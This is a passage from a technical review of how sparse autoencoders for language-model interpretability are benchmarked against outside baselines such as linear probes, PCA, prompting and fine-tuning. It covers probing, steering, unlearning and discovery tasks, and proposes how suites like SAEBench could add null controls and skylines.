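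This is consistent with Korznikov and colleagues' finding that their soft-frozen and fully trained SAEs score similarly on RAVEL. In both cases, much of a high score may come from the mask rather than the dictionary. Mueller and colleagues say they didn't search extensively for the best settings of any method, so all the scores could probably rise.

### Unlearning hazardous biology

In unlearning, the aim is to remove a body of knowledge, usually by fine-tuning. A common reference method is Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which trains the model to have useless activations on the texts it should forget and unchanged ones on everything else:

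$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\,\|h(x) - c\,u\|^2 \;+\; \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\,\|h(x) - h_0(x)\|^2$$

Here $h$ is the activation vector of the model in training, $h_0$ is the original model's activation vector, $u$ is a fixed random direction, and $c$ sets how far training pushes $h$. The weight $\beta$ sets how strongly the method protects other knowledge.

Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, compared SAEs with the fine-tuning method RMU on two small Gemma models. They used WMDP-bio, the test of hazardous biology that SAEBench also uses. Setting a single biology latent to a negative value made the model fail some of the questions with few side effects. When they used several latents to cover more topics, the side effects were similar to those of RMU or larger. They concluded that either SAEs or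 the way of intervening on them would have to improve before SAEs could match fine-tuning.

They also found that setting the latents to zero didn't work and that they had to use negative values. If a latent simply contained the knowledge, zeroing it should have been enough. The negative values may instead work by disrupting the model's processing whenever the topic comes up, which would make the method more like RMU than its description in terms of biology latents suggests.

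SAEBench's unlearning score uses much the same procedure but leaves out the comparison with RMU, a fine-tuning method, so someone who reads only SAEBench wouldn't learn that RMU had done at least as well.

Later work reports better results for SAEs. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) builds on the comparison by Farrell and colleagues and changes the clamping procedure. It reports retaining safe knowledge better than both the earlier SAE method and RMU. Because a method can retain more safe knowledge simply by removing less overall, retention is best compared when both methods have removed the same amount of hazardous knowledge.

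Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025), in *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, introduced Dynamic SAE Guardrails. The method uses SAE latents to detect whether an input concerns the forbidden topic, and intervenes only if it does. They report a better balance between forgetting and general ability than leading fine-tuning methods. Those methods are an appropriate baseline, and the result contradicts the earlier conclusion that SAEs performed worse than other methods.

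However, a method that first decides whether to act is partly a classifier, and linear probes usually detect topics at least as well as SAEs. A probe that recognises hazardous biology and makes the model refuse would be a simple rival with the same structure. Beating RMU shows that acting selectively works better than changing the model for every input, but a comparison with the probe is needed to show whether selective action requires an SAE.

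Clamping latents while the model runs leaves its weights unchanged, so anyone who has the weights can leave out the SAE and get the original model back. RMU changes the weights, although further training can often undo it. The difference hardly matters when a company serves a model through its own website, but clamping offers little protection for a model that anyone can download.

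## Whether scores inside a suite predict usefulness outside it

A suite without external baselines could still be a good guide to usefulness if its scores had predictive validity, meaning that they predicted results the suite doesn't measure. SAEBench would have predictive validity if SAEs with higher scores also helped more on tasks outside the suite.

Predicting which SAE will do best on a task is easier than predicting whether any SAE is worth using for it. Suppose an SAE with suite score $s$ scores exactly $u = 0.45 + 0.5s$ on an outside task (the numbers are invented). An SAE that scores 0.70 in the suite gets 0.80 on the task, and one that scores 0.80 gets 0.85, so the suite predicts the order perfectly. But if a linear probe gets 0.95 on the task, an SAE needs a suite score of 1.00 to match it. Under the "quiver" rule of Kantamneni and colleagues, a practitioner would keep using the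 probe, so going from 0.70 to 0.80 in the suite would add nothing.

### Interpretability and steering across 90 SAEs

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, tested whether an SAE's interpretability score predicts how well it steers a model. They trained 90 SAEs, covering five designs, six values of L0 from about 50 to 820, and three models (Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-3B). For each SAE, they compared SAEBench's autointerp score with an average steering score based on AxBench's rating scheme. The steering targets were the descriptions of 100 latents from the same SAE.

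They measured agreement with Kendall's rank correlation, which compares the SAEs two at a time:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in opposite orders}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

The result was 0.298. If there are no ties, this means the more interpretable SAE was also better for steering in 65% of the 4,005 pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.16 to 0.42, so the link is probably real but fairly weak. The link also varied between groups of SAEs.

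| SAEs compared | Number | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|
| All | 90 | 0.30 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 30 | 0.22 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 30 | 0.31 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 30 | 0.46 |
| L0 about 50 | 15 | 0.54 |
| L0 about 80 | 15 | 0.35 |
| L0 about 160 | 15 | 0.18 |
| L0 about 320 | 15 | 0.18 |
| L0 about 520 | 15 | −0.22 |
| L0 about 820 | 15 | −0.05 |

The autointerp score predicted steering performance moderately well among SAEs with an L0 of about 50, but weakly or not at all among denser ones. The average correlation across the six L0 groups is 0.17, with a confidence interval that includes zero. Karvonen and colleagues had found that sparser SAEs tend to score better on autointerp, so differences in sparsity may explain part of the overall correlation.

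Someone developing a new SAE usually compares designs on one model at a similar L0. None of these groups matches that, because the L0 groups mix three models and the model groups mix six levels of L0. Holding both constant would leave only five SAEs per group.

The set-up also favours a positive correlation, because a wrong description of a latent lowers both scores. On the other hand, noise makes the correlation look weaker than it is. For ordinary correlations, the standard formula is

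$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\,\sqrt{R_s\,R_u}$$

where $R_s$ and $R_u$ are the reliabilities of the two scores, meaning how well each would correlate with itself in a repeat measurement. If both were 0.6, a true correlation of 0.5 would appear as 0.3. Noise is a real concern here because every SAE had its own 100 concepts and each concept had only five test instructions.

### After selecting the latents that steer best

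Wang and colleagues suspected that latents with little effect on the output were hiding a stronger link. They therefore looked at how much each latent changes the model's next-token probabilities. For the $k$ most likely tokens they compute

$$C_k = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \log p_j$$

with and without the latent turned up, and prefer latents for which $C_k$ changes most in either direction.

This selection raised the average steering score from 0.133 to 0.328 on Gemma-2-2B, from 0.171 to 0.399 on Qwen-2.5-3B and from 0.142 to 0.289 on Gemma-2-9B. Selecting by the output score of Arad and colleagues gave 0.233, 0.292 and 0.255 respectively. Wang and colleagues report a 52.5% advantage over the output score in their abstract, but these averages imply 13 to 41%, perhaps because the 52.5% is an average of the percentage gains of individual SAEs. They also tried several subsets of latents and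 kept the best one for each SAE, which may have inflated the scores.

They then report that the correlation with interpretability disappears, at −0.07 with a confidence interval from −0.20 to 0.07. However, this correlation is between interpretability and the percentage gain from selection, not the steering score afterwards. Suppose selection lifts the more interpretable of two SAEs from 0.20 to 0.40 and the other from 0.10 to 0.25. The more interpretable one still steers better, but its gain is 100% and the other's is 150%. The result therefore shows that interpretability doesn't predict an SAE's percentage gain from selection, but leaves open whether it predicts how well the selected latents steer.

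On both Gemma models, even the selected latents score less than half as high as prompting did in AxBench. The two studies used different concepts, so the gaps are approximate. Even if autointerp had predicted steering perfectly, it would have identified the best of the 90 SAEs, but a user would probably still have done better with a prompt.

### Other scores as predictors

Reconstruction and sparsity don't seem to predict steering well either. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) compared 13 Gemma Scope SAEs for the same layer as defenses against jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safety training. Neither L0 nor the share of unexplained variance had a consistent relationship with the trade-off between blocking jailbreaks and keeping the model useful. The paper suggests that it matters more whether an SAE happens to contain directions relevant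 to jailbreaks. Very poor reconstruction would probably still do harm, according to the paper, but none of the 13 SAEs was that bad. Jørgensen and Hansen likewise saw signs that both sparse and dense SAEs can work for steering.

The results are similar for single latents. In *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), AI agents search SAE dictionaries for latents that match a concept. Several agents found latents that separated texts with and without the concept almost perfectly, but very few of these latents steered the model reliably. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) proposes measuring whether a latent has similar effects in different contexts, because the texts that activate it don't show this.

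Predictors based on a latent's output may not carry over between settings. *From Input to Output* (2026) tested a filter that uses descriptions of both what activates a latent and what the latent does to the output. On 500 AxBench concepts for layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, the researchers measured the area under a curve of steering score against the share of concepts kept. On this measure, their filter beat the output-score filter by 30.5% and no filter by 23.2%. These figures imply that the output-score filter did about 6% worse than no filter, although it had clearly helped in Wang and colleagues' experiment on a different layer of the same model.

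All this evidence concerns steering, and autointerp seems to be the only one of SAEBench's eight metrics that has had a large test of this kind. Chanin's tests on synthetic data covered several of the other metrics, but they concern an SAE's quality rather than its usefulness.

### A target for small improvements

One argument for comparing SAEs only with each other is that their developers need to know whether a change improves them. *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning* (2025) tests whether SAEs learn better if the activations are first rescaled to vary equally in every direction. It uses two measures of reconstruction plus SAEBench's one-latent probing, SCR and TPP. *C²R* (2026) adds a term to the training loss to reduce absorption and the splitting of one concept across several latents, and evaluates the result with SAEBench's code. In both cases the natural comparison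 is the same SAE with and without the change, since a linear probe would score the same either way.

Some metrics also don't apply to other methods. Absorption can only occur between latents, which a prompt doesn't have, and a fine-tuned model has no reconstruction error or L0. These metrics are still worth keeping because they can help a developer find faults in an autoencoder.

But a target for development is only useful if reaching it leads to better SAEs. Chanin later advised against two of the whitening paper's five metrics, SCR and TPP. Scores are also least repeatable for small changes. For Chanin's four Matryoshka variants, the rankings on one-latent probing had an average correlation of −0.33 between training seeds. He takes such low values to mean that there is no consistent ranking, and a score whose rankings don't hold after retraining is unlikely to predict usefulness.

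With an external baseline, developers could still work on small improvements, and they could also see how much of the gap to the best alternative each change has closed.

### Fixed metrics in a young field

A broader objection is that interpretability may be too young a field for any fixed metric. In *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, an essay Anthropic published in March 2024, Olah and Jermyn argue that mature sciences can rely on summary numbers because they already know which hypotheses to test. Interpretability researchers don't yet agree on whether it makes sense to describe a model in terms of features. A single number may help them choose between two hypotheses but does little to help them find new ones. Olah and Jermyn give the example of a nineteenth-century physicist trying to explain the Sun's energy, who would have missed nuclear physics entirely.

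They also warn against carefully measuring a metric without establishing that it tracks the property it is supposed to represent. Their own team had made this mistake with a new tanh-based penalty for training SAEs. The summary numbers looked promising until the researchers inspected the features and found that the numbers were misleading.

These are good reasons for caution, but they apply to the current SAEBench at least as much as to a suite with outside methods. In the tanh example, numbers about the SAE itself were misleading. A practical task with an external baseline is less prone to this problem, because doing the task better than the baseline has some value whatever features turn out to be.

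Olah and Jermyn acknowledge that qualitative inspection has its own risks. They suggest trusting patterns, such as the cells Robert Hooke saw through his microscope, that are too complex to be noise and can't have come from another source. The second condition is hard to check for SAEs. Heap and colleagues found latents with clear meanings in transformers with random weights, where the structure presumably came from the text rather than from anything the model had learned.

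Christopher Potts of Stanford, a co-author of AxBench, replied to Olah and Jermyn in the notes to a comic rap about interpretability that he posted in June 2026. He sympathises with their wish for free exploration and shares the worry that benchmarks lead people to refine old ideas instead of trying new ones. But he thinks the lack of benchmarks makes it harder for new ideas to get noticed. He argues that people are likely to listen if an unfashionable method does well on a benchmark, whereas without benchmarks popular groups get attention whatever they do and everyone else has to keep defending their assumptions. Potts, who began his career in linguistics, points out that Noam Chomsky's Minimalist Program is still called a "program" more than 30 years after it began.

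Potts also argues that benchmarks don't have to become permanent standards, because they are cheap to make. His team created AxBench in a few months on a very small budget, and he thinks a company like Anthropic could produce a new variant every week. If a benchmark is easy to replace, a whole field is less likely to spend years optimising for it. However, frequent replacement would make progress harder to track over time, and Potts has an obvious interest in defending benchmarks like his own. His argument still seems right about outside methods in particular, since a suite that accepts only SAEs can't test a completely different approach.

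### Finding concepts that nobody has named

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) offer a different defence of SAEs in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*. They observe that probing, steering and unlearning all begin with a concept that someone has already chosen, and there are many good ways to act on a chosen concept. SAEs have done better when the task is to find the concept, for example when researchers want to know what makes people click on a headline. An "unknown" concept in this sense can be a familiar one, like surprise, that the researcher didn't know was the answer.

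Peng and colleagues give two reasons why SAEs might suit hypothesis generation. First, an SAE produces a list of concepts that is long enough to be expressive and short enough to search. Second, errors matter less than in detection, because researchers can test a hypothesis without the SAE. If a latent suggests that headlines about surprise get more clicks, they can label the headlines for surprise directly and check. A latent that misses some of the relevant headlines would make a poor detector, but it can still suggest a good hypothesis.

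If Peng and colleagues are right, SAEs' losses to probes and prompts don't settle whether SAEs are useful. But their argument is a poor defence of SAEBench, whose tests for probing, absorption, SCR, TPP, RAVEL and unlearning also all start from known concepts. They acknowledge the opposing view that the most important problems involve known concepts.

A physics study shows the difference between the two kinds of work. In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model*, Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues (2026) trained an SAE with 1,024 latents on a model that estimates the direction a neutrino came from, using data from IceCube, a detector in the Antarctic ice. A linear probe on the model's activations predicted the error of that estimate with an AUC of 0.925, but no single latent passed the team's validation tests for this task.

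Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues say the probe and the SAE answer "a slightly different question". The probe uses the labels and can combine all 256 entries of the activation vector to predict the error as well as possible. The SAE has no labels and is meant to isolate pieces of information that researchers can name and test one at a time. For example, one latent responded to bright, clean events with an AUROC of 0.91, and still reached 0.79 after the researchers matched events on brightness, pulse counts and direction.

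This is a fair distinction, but the SAE should still be compared with another method that does the same task. The team compared it with PCA, which also works without labels. PCA found much the same structure. The SAE's advantage was that it divided the data more finely, with separate latents for clean and noisy events, which PCA put on a single axis.

The researchers also used the SAE to find possible patterns they hadn't been looking for, such as latents that became more active for events from one side of the detector, but none passed the validation tests. The study's practical gain came from a new component that predicts the error of each direction estimate. Keeping the 20% of events with the lowest predicted error gave a median error of 3.2°, compared with 20.2° when selecting by the best single detector measurement. The SAE helped motivate this component and explain what it relies on,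 but the component reads the model's ordinary activations, not the latents.

### Outside methods for discovery

SAE methods for discovery can also be compared with outside methods. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, Movva, Peng and colleagues trained an SAE on numerical representations of texts, picked the latents that best predicted an outcome, and had a language model describe them. They tested these descriptions as hypotheses on headlines, restaurant reviews and speeches in the US Congress. Of 60 hypotheses from the SAE method, 45 were statistically significant, compared with at most 24 for any of three other methods, which included a topic model and methods based on language models. The SAE method also cost less than a tenth as much as the methods based on language models.

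Their work suggests that readable latents may matter more for discovery than for steering. Let $S(Z)$ be the difference in the average outcome (on a scale from 0 to 1) between texts where a latent fires and texts where it doesn't, and $S(\hat Z)$ the same difference for texts that do and don't fit its description. Movva and colleagues prove that

$$|S(\hat Z) - S(Z)| \;\le\; \frac{1 - \min(\text{precision},\,\text{recall})}{\min\big(P(\hat Z = 0),\,P(Z = 0)\big)}$$

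where precision and recall measure how well the description matches the latent. If $S(Z)$ is 0.20, precision and recall are both 0.90, and the latent and the concept are each absent from 95% of texts, the description must have a difference of at least 0.095. With precision and recall of 0.70 the formula guarantees nothing. In their experiments, more accurate descriptions also made better predictions. This compares descriptions rather than whole SAEs, but it gives autointerp a plausible connection to a practical task.

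Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, used SAEs to find differences between the outputs of language models. They reported finding larger differences than a language model did by reading the outputs, at between an eighth and a half of the cost, measured in tokens processed. This measure leaves out the cost of training the SAE, although public SAEs are free to use.

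Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, revisited this result with an improved baseline. The baseline uses a language model to describe how two models' answers to the same prompt differ, clusters the descriptions, and uses the language model to turn each cluster into a hypothesis, such as "model A uses more tables". The SAE method passes the answers through a separate model and looks for latents that fire more often on one model's answers. Both methods used 1,000 real user prompts, and a language-model judge tested their hypotheses on 500 others.

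Kempf and colleagues also changed how to score the hypotheses. Let $f$ be the share of cases in which a described behaviour appears, and $a$ the share of those in which the hypothesis names the right model. The net difference between the models is then

$$f\,a - f\,(1-a) = f\,(2a-1)$$

A single score for the difference between models can't separate how often a behaviour appears from how accurately it predicts the model. A behaviour that appears in 10% of cases, always in the predicted model, scores 0.10, and so does one that appears in every case but in the predicted model only 55% of the time. Kempf and colleagues therefore report frequency and accuracy separately, along with ratings of how interesting and how abstract each hypothesis is.

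In three experiments, the two methods were about equal on accuracy, frequency and interest. The language model gave more abstract descriptions, while the SAE found smaller details. When one version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite used more tables than another, the language model identified the tables and the SAE identified more vertical bars and hyphens. Only the language model detected that fine-tuning had cut a Qwen model's answers from an average of 496 tokens to 68. So the SAE could still be worth using for fine details, or for its lower cost if it is still cheaper than the improved baseline.

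In *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on an image model without labels and checked how many labelled kinds of object they had rediscovered. A basic ReLU SAE had a reasonably good latent for 26% of them, compared with 8% for PCA and 3% for k-means clustering with as many clusters as the SAE had latents. A Matryoshka SAE reached about 40%, even though its reconstruction error was three and a half times as large as the ReLU SAE's. Choosing between these two SAEs by reconstruction would therefore have favoured the one that rediscovered fewer kinds of object. The two also differ greatly in sparsity (an L0 of 6.5 against 379), so the Matryoshka SAE's nested design may not fully explain its advantage.

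*Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models* (Girrbach and Akata, 2025) also reports that SAEs produce more coherent topics than strong topic-model baselines do on texts and images. SAEs do better in these comparisons than in the ones on probing and steering, though their advantage over language models depends on how good the baseline is.

Potts doubts that SAEs are as suited to open-ended discovery as their supporters think. An SAE's dictionary has a fixed size, and nobody has shown that it will reliably include the most general or most common concepts in a model. If a concept is missing, the only way to learn more with SAEs is to change the set-up and train again, which is expensive. He estimates that training the Gemma Scope collection would cost more than $200,000 in computing time. The neutrino study had this problem on a small scale. Its SAE on the last layer had no usable latent for depth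 in the detector, but an SAE on the second layer had one with an AUROC of 0.986.

Missed discoveries are hard to count with any method. Kempf and colleagues' metrics score only the hypotheses a method produces, not the real differences it overlooks. They could check for a miss in one experiment because they knew that a Gemma model had been fine-tuned to assume its users were women. Neither the SAE nor the language model found this assumption, apparently because it hardly ever showed in the Gemma model's answers.

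## How outside baselines could be built into a suite

SAEBench could report how other methods perform on most of its tasks without changing how it ranks SAEs. The right comparators depend on the metric. The table lists proposed comparators, mostly methods that researchers have already tried.

| Metric | Null control | External baseline | Skyline |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | None | None makes sense | None |
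| Loss recovered | Frozen-decoder SAE at the same L0 | PCA that keeps only the largest components; k-means | The unmodified model |
| Autointerp | Frozen-encoder SAE | Neurons; PCA components | A judge that knows the exact rule of an artificial latent |
| Sparse probing | Frozen-encoder SAE | Linear probe on the whole vector; attention probe | Probe trained on many more labels |
| Absorption | Frozen-encoder SAE | None makes sense | No absorption |
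| SCR | Removing random latents | Removing the gender probe's direction | Classifier trained on the right labels |
| TPP | Removing random latents | Removing each class's difference-in-means direction | Target probe at chance, other probes unchanged |
| RAVEL | Frozen-decoder SAE | Mask on neurons; MDAS | MDAS |
| Unlearning | Clamping random latents | RMU; a probe that triggers a refusal | Hazardous questions at chance, other abilities intact |
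| Steering (not in SAEBench) | Random latent | Prompt; LoRA; difference-in-means | Full marks from the judge |

L0 and absorption apply only to dictionaries of latents, so they have no outside baseline, but both still belong in a suite as diagnostics for developers.

A null control should disable the part of the SAE that the score is meant to measure. For probing and autointerp, that part is the encoder. RAVEL scores also depend on the directions that an edit adds to the activation vector, so a frozen decoder is a reasonable control for RAVEL. MDAS appears in two columns because it is both a practical alternative to SAEs and a skyline.

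The cheapest baseline to add is the one for SCR, since the suite already trains the gender probe. If $p$ is the probe's direction, scaled to length one, the baseline replaces each activation vector $x$ with

$$x' = x - (x\cdot p)\,p$$

and tests the biased classifier again. This wouldn't fix the problems that Chanin found with SCR, but it would tell a user whether removing 20 latents corrects the bias any better than removing one direction.

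### Wrapping an outside method as an autoencoder

A suite can include outside methods by wrapping them in the encode and decode interface that SAEs use, as Karvonen and colleagues did with PCA. The same interface works for neurons, k-means clusters, and classical sparse coding, the technique from which SAEs descend.

An SAE's encoder estimates the activations $h$ in a single pass. Sparse coding instead solves a small optimisation problem for every vector:

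$$h^* = \arg\min_h\; \tfrac{1}{2}\|x - Dh\|_2^2 + \lambda\|h\|_1$$

where $D$ is the dictionary. An algorithm called FISTA does this in repeated steps. Each step adjusts $h$ to reduce the reconstruction error, then moves every entry towards zero, and entries that are already small become exactly zero. To learn the dictionary as well, the method alternates between solving for $h$ and updating $D$. The encode function can contain the whole solver, so a suite like SAEBench wouldn't need a new interface for it, though encoding would be slower.

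In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) used sparse coding as a baseline on eight of SAEBench's text-classification datasets. They trained a classifier on each method's activations, apparently using all the latents rather than just the best few. The table shows average accuracy in percent over three seeds.

| Method | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse coding | 92.38 | 95.79 |
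| SAE | 92.21 | 94.63 |
| Linear probe on raw activations | 92.21 | 95.62 |

On Gemma-2-2B, sparse coding beat the SAE on all eight datasets, by 0.3 to 2.2 percentage points. Sparse coding's average lead over the linear probe was only 0.17 points, or about 2.4 standard errors, which is weak evidence with three seeds. Someone who only wants a classifier would still choose the probe because it is much simpler.

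Sparse coding is more useful for diagnosis. If it clearly beats an SAE of the same size, the problem is how the SAE learns or encodes, and the idea of a sparse dictionary may still be sound. On synthetic data, Barin-Pacela and colleagues kept an SAE's learned dictionary but replaced its encoder with FISTA. Recovery of the true features hardly improved, so the dictionary was the main problem. Sparse coding also had trouble learning dictionaries once there were thousands of features.

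The paper's title also says linear probes fail, but that result comes from synthetic data whose test set combines features in new ways. The tests on real models had no new combinations, and the probes did well.

Wrapping has a hidden difficulty with small dictionaries. Suppose someone wraps ten probe directions as a dictionary with ten latents. Ten directions can't reconstruct a vector with 2,304 entries, so putting the reconstruction into the model would destroy most of what the model knows about the text. The solution is to keep the part that the dictionary misses. Lamsiyah and colleagues write this as

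$$x' = x + D(z' - z)$$

where $z$ holds the latents' activations before the edit and $z'$ those after it. If nothing changes in $z$, nothing changes in $x$, however poor the dictionary is at reconstruction.

SAEBench usually keeps the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct in SCR and TPP, but discards it in RAVEL. Karvonen and colleagues discarded it there because keeping it frequently lowered the SAEs' disentanglement scores by about 0.02. That is a small drop for an SAE that reconstructs well, whereas discarding the unreconstructed part would rule out a wrapped set of probe directions. A suite open to outside methods would have to keep this part or report scores both with and without it.

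Prompts and fine-tuned models don't fit the wrapper. Neither does an attention probe, because it combines several tokens and the encode function works on one vector at a time.

### Supervised dictionaries

The closest early precedent for a wrapped outside method is the supervised dictionary that Makelov and colleagues built in 2024 for sentences about Mary and John. In its simplest form, such a dictionary has one direction for each value $v$ of each labelled attribute $a$:

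$$u_{a,v} = \mathbb{E}[x \mid a = v] - \mathbb{E}[x]$$

The reconstruction of a prompt's activation vector is the overall average plus the directions for that prompt's values. It has the same form as an SAE's reconstruction, so researchers can test both with the same edits, such as replacing one name's direction with another's.

In this simple form, the encoder needs the labels of each new prompt, but SAEBench's encode function doesn't receive them. A wrapped version would need probes to predict the labels from the vector, so its score would also depend on the probes.

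Karvonen and colleagues mention supervised dictionaries as earlier work and object that building one takes knowledge of the particular task, which makes the approach hard to scale. They also describe SAGE, a 2024 framework that finds the relevant parts of a model automatically and computes supervised dictionaries there. The objection is a good reason not to expect a supervised dictionary for every concept in a model, but it matters less for a suite with a fixed list of tasks. SAEBench already has labels for professions, product categories and facts about cities, and somebody would need to build the dictionaries only once per model and layer.

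### Defining a task by its inputs and outputs

The other way to include outside methods is to specify only what every method receives and what it must produce. For probing, a method would receive 4,000 labelled texts and produce a yes or no for each of 1,000 new ones. For steering, it would receive a concept and an instruction and produce an answer. Methods that use prompting, fine-tuning or an SAE can all do this, and the same code can score them all.

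AxBench works this way for steering. A newer example is CLaS-Bench, a 2026 benchmark by Gurgurov and colleagues that tests whether a method can make Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answer in a chosen language. Its score, from 0 to 100, is the harmonic mean of how often the answer is in the right language and how relevant it is to the question, averaged over 32 languages. Lamsiyah and colleagues reanalysed the benchmark's results.

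| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Difference-in-means on the residual stream | 84.5 |
| Prompt in English | 67.7 |
| Prompt in the target language | 67.3 |
| Linear probe direction | 48.6 |
| Difference-in-means on SAE latents | 42.3 |
| PCA direction | 15.1 |

Prompting did worse than a steering vector here, although it did much better than one on AxBench. No outside method is best on every task, so a suite that added only prompting, or only probes, could make SAEs look better than they are on some tasks.

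RAVEL and unlearning could take this form fairly easily, because SAEBench already scores the model's written completions for RAVEL and its answers to multiple-choice questions for unlearning. A baseline for RAVEL could be a single sentence telling the model to assume that Paris is in Japan. If that prompt outscored the SAE, it would show that an SAE is a roundabout way to get this behaviour, but not that the SAE had failed to separate country from language, which is what RAVEL is meant to test.

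An input–output task scores only what a method produces, so it can't measure absorption, reconstruction or how readable the latents are, or show a developer why an SAE lost. A suite therefore needs both routes, with wrapped methods for the diagnostic metrics and open entry for tasks that people might want done for their own sake. On the open tasks, it could also run the toolkit test, which measures whether adding an SAE to the other methods improves the result.

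### What to match and what to report

A comparison can easily favour either autoencoders or outside methods. The fairest general rule is to give every method the same information and let each use it in its own way.

**Labels.** Every method should have the same labelled examples, including those used to choose latents or settings. The kind of information matters as well as the amount. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe LatDefuse, a method that repairs wrong answers by adjusting latents until the model favours the correct answer. LatDefuse is given that answer in advance, while the rival methods in the study were given different privileged information, namely which documents were relevant and which were distractors. None of the scores therefore measures how well a method would find and correct mistakes by itself.

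**Number of directions.** A suite should state how many directions a method uses on one input and how many it could choose from. In *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026) had to decide which of these numbers to match. CLIP is an OpenAI model that matches images with captions. Fine-tuning it on photographs makes it better at classifying similar photographs but often worse on sketches and other unusual images. The researchers reduced this damage by adding a penalty for changing the image vectors in ways the SAE couldn't express and for activating latents that had been inactive before fine-tuning.

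Their SAE has 2,048 latents, of which 16 are active on each image. Their PCA baseline uses 16 components, matching the number of active latents. The table shows accuracy in percent, and its last column is an average over four sets of unusual images.

| Fine-tuning method | Ordinary photographs | Unusual images |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 81.3 | 59.1 |
| WiSE-FT, an earlier method | 81.7 | 64.4 |
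| Penalty on the squared change | 82.8 | 64.5 |
| PCA penalty, 16 components | 82.6 | 64.5 |
| SAE penalty | 82.9 | 64.6 |

The SAE appears to add 5.5 points on unusual images when compared only with ordinary fine-tuning. Comparison with the two simple penalties shows that nearly all of this gain comes from keeping the vectors close to their starting values, and Morelli and colleagues call the SAE's remaining gain marginal. However, they found a larger advantage over the squared-change penalty on wildlife-camera photographs.

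Matching the number of PCA components to the SAE's 16 active latents is sensible but doesn't make the two methods equal. The PCA baseline uses the same 16 components for every image, while the SAE can use a different 16 latents each time. The image vector has 512 entries, so another version of PCA could compute all 512 components and keep the 16 largest for each image. The penalties also differ, since the PCA penalty discourages any change along its components and the SAE penalty discourages only newly active latents.

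**Layers and tokens.** All methods should have access to the same layers and tokens, and validation results should determine which ones each method uses. Otherwise an SAE can lose because nobody trained one at the best layer, or win because the other method was given only the last token. In CLaS-Bench, SAEs were available at five layers, and Lamsiyah and colleagues give this as one reason not to attribute the SAE's low score to its dictionary. This reason may be weak, since the winning difference-in-means direction came from layer 20, where an SAE was also available. The researchers used the SAE at layer 25, presumably because it worked better there.

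SAEBench has a similar problem in its probing test. Karvonen and colleagues average activations over a text because this gave slightly higher accuracy than taking the maximum. A baseline that works better with the maximum or with an attention probe should be tested that way.

**Tuning effort.** Each method should get the same number of trials on the validation data, and the suite should publish that number. In the CLIP study, Morelli and colleagues tried four other SAEs with different widths or numbers of active latents, without readjusting the strength of the penalties. Those SAEs' average accuracy on unusual images works out at 60.7 to 62.4%, below that of both simple penalties, so the SAE's narrow lead depended on finding a good setting.

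Steering strength has to be tuned separately for each method, because the same value can change the model's activation vector by different amounts. If one dictionary's directions are twice as long as another's, a latent activation of 5 changes that vector twice as much.

A suite should report separate scores for latents that a user finds by their published descriptions and latents selected using labelled examples, because the two scores differed widely on AxBench's detection task.

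A suite should report training compute and analyst time next to the score rather than include them in it. Any formula that combined them would have to set how much money a gain in accuracy is worth, and users differ on that. Someone who downloads a public SAE pays nothing for its training, while someone who works on a new model pays the full cost of training one.

The CLIP study is a good example of how to report compute. It reports 56 minutes for storing the image vectors and 14 minutes for training the SAE, followed by roughly 18 hours of fine-tuning. A suite could measure analyst time as the minutes a person spends reading latents, writing prompts or checking labels. Supporters of SAEs often say that SAEs save analyst time, so leaving it out would be unfair to SAEs.

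### A normalised score and the choice of control

With a null control and a skyline, a suite can put an SAE's score on a common scale:

$$N = \frac{S_{\text{SAE}} - S_{\text{control}}}{S_{\text{skyline}} - S_{\text{control}}}$$

An SAE that does no better than the control scores 0, and one that matches the skyline scores 1. The SCR formula is similar but uses the biased classifier instead of the control.

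RAVEL scores are available for all three, but they come from two papers and serve only as an illustration. Korznikov and colleagues report 0.720 for a trained BatchTopK SAE at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, along with scores for several controls. The skyline of 0.87 is the MDAS result from Karvonen and colleagues.

| Control | Control's score | Normalised score of the trained SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen encoder, drawn to resemble real activations | 0.400 | 0.68 |
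| Frozen decoder, drawn uniformly | 0.562 | 0.51 |
| Frozen encoder, drawn uniformly | 0.641 | 0.34 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.728 | −0.06 |

How close the same SAE comes to the skyline depends on the control. With the frozen decoder as the control, the SAE is about half of the way to the skyline (0.158 / 0.308 = 0.51). With the soft-frozen decoder, it is slightly below the control (−0.008 / 0.142 = −0.06).

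Both extremes are poor zero points. The control that scores 0.400 does worse than making no edit, which should score about 0.5, so almost any SAE would look good next to it. The soft-frozen decoder is too strong a baseline because it keeps much of the learning that a null control is supposed to remove, so a score of −0.06 doesn't mean that the SAE learned nothing.

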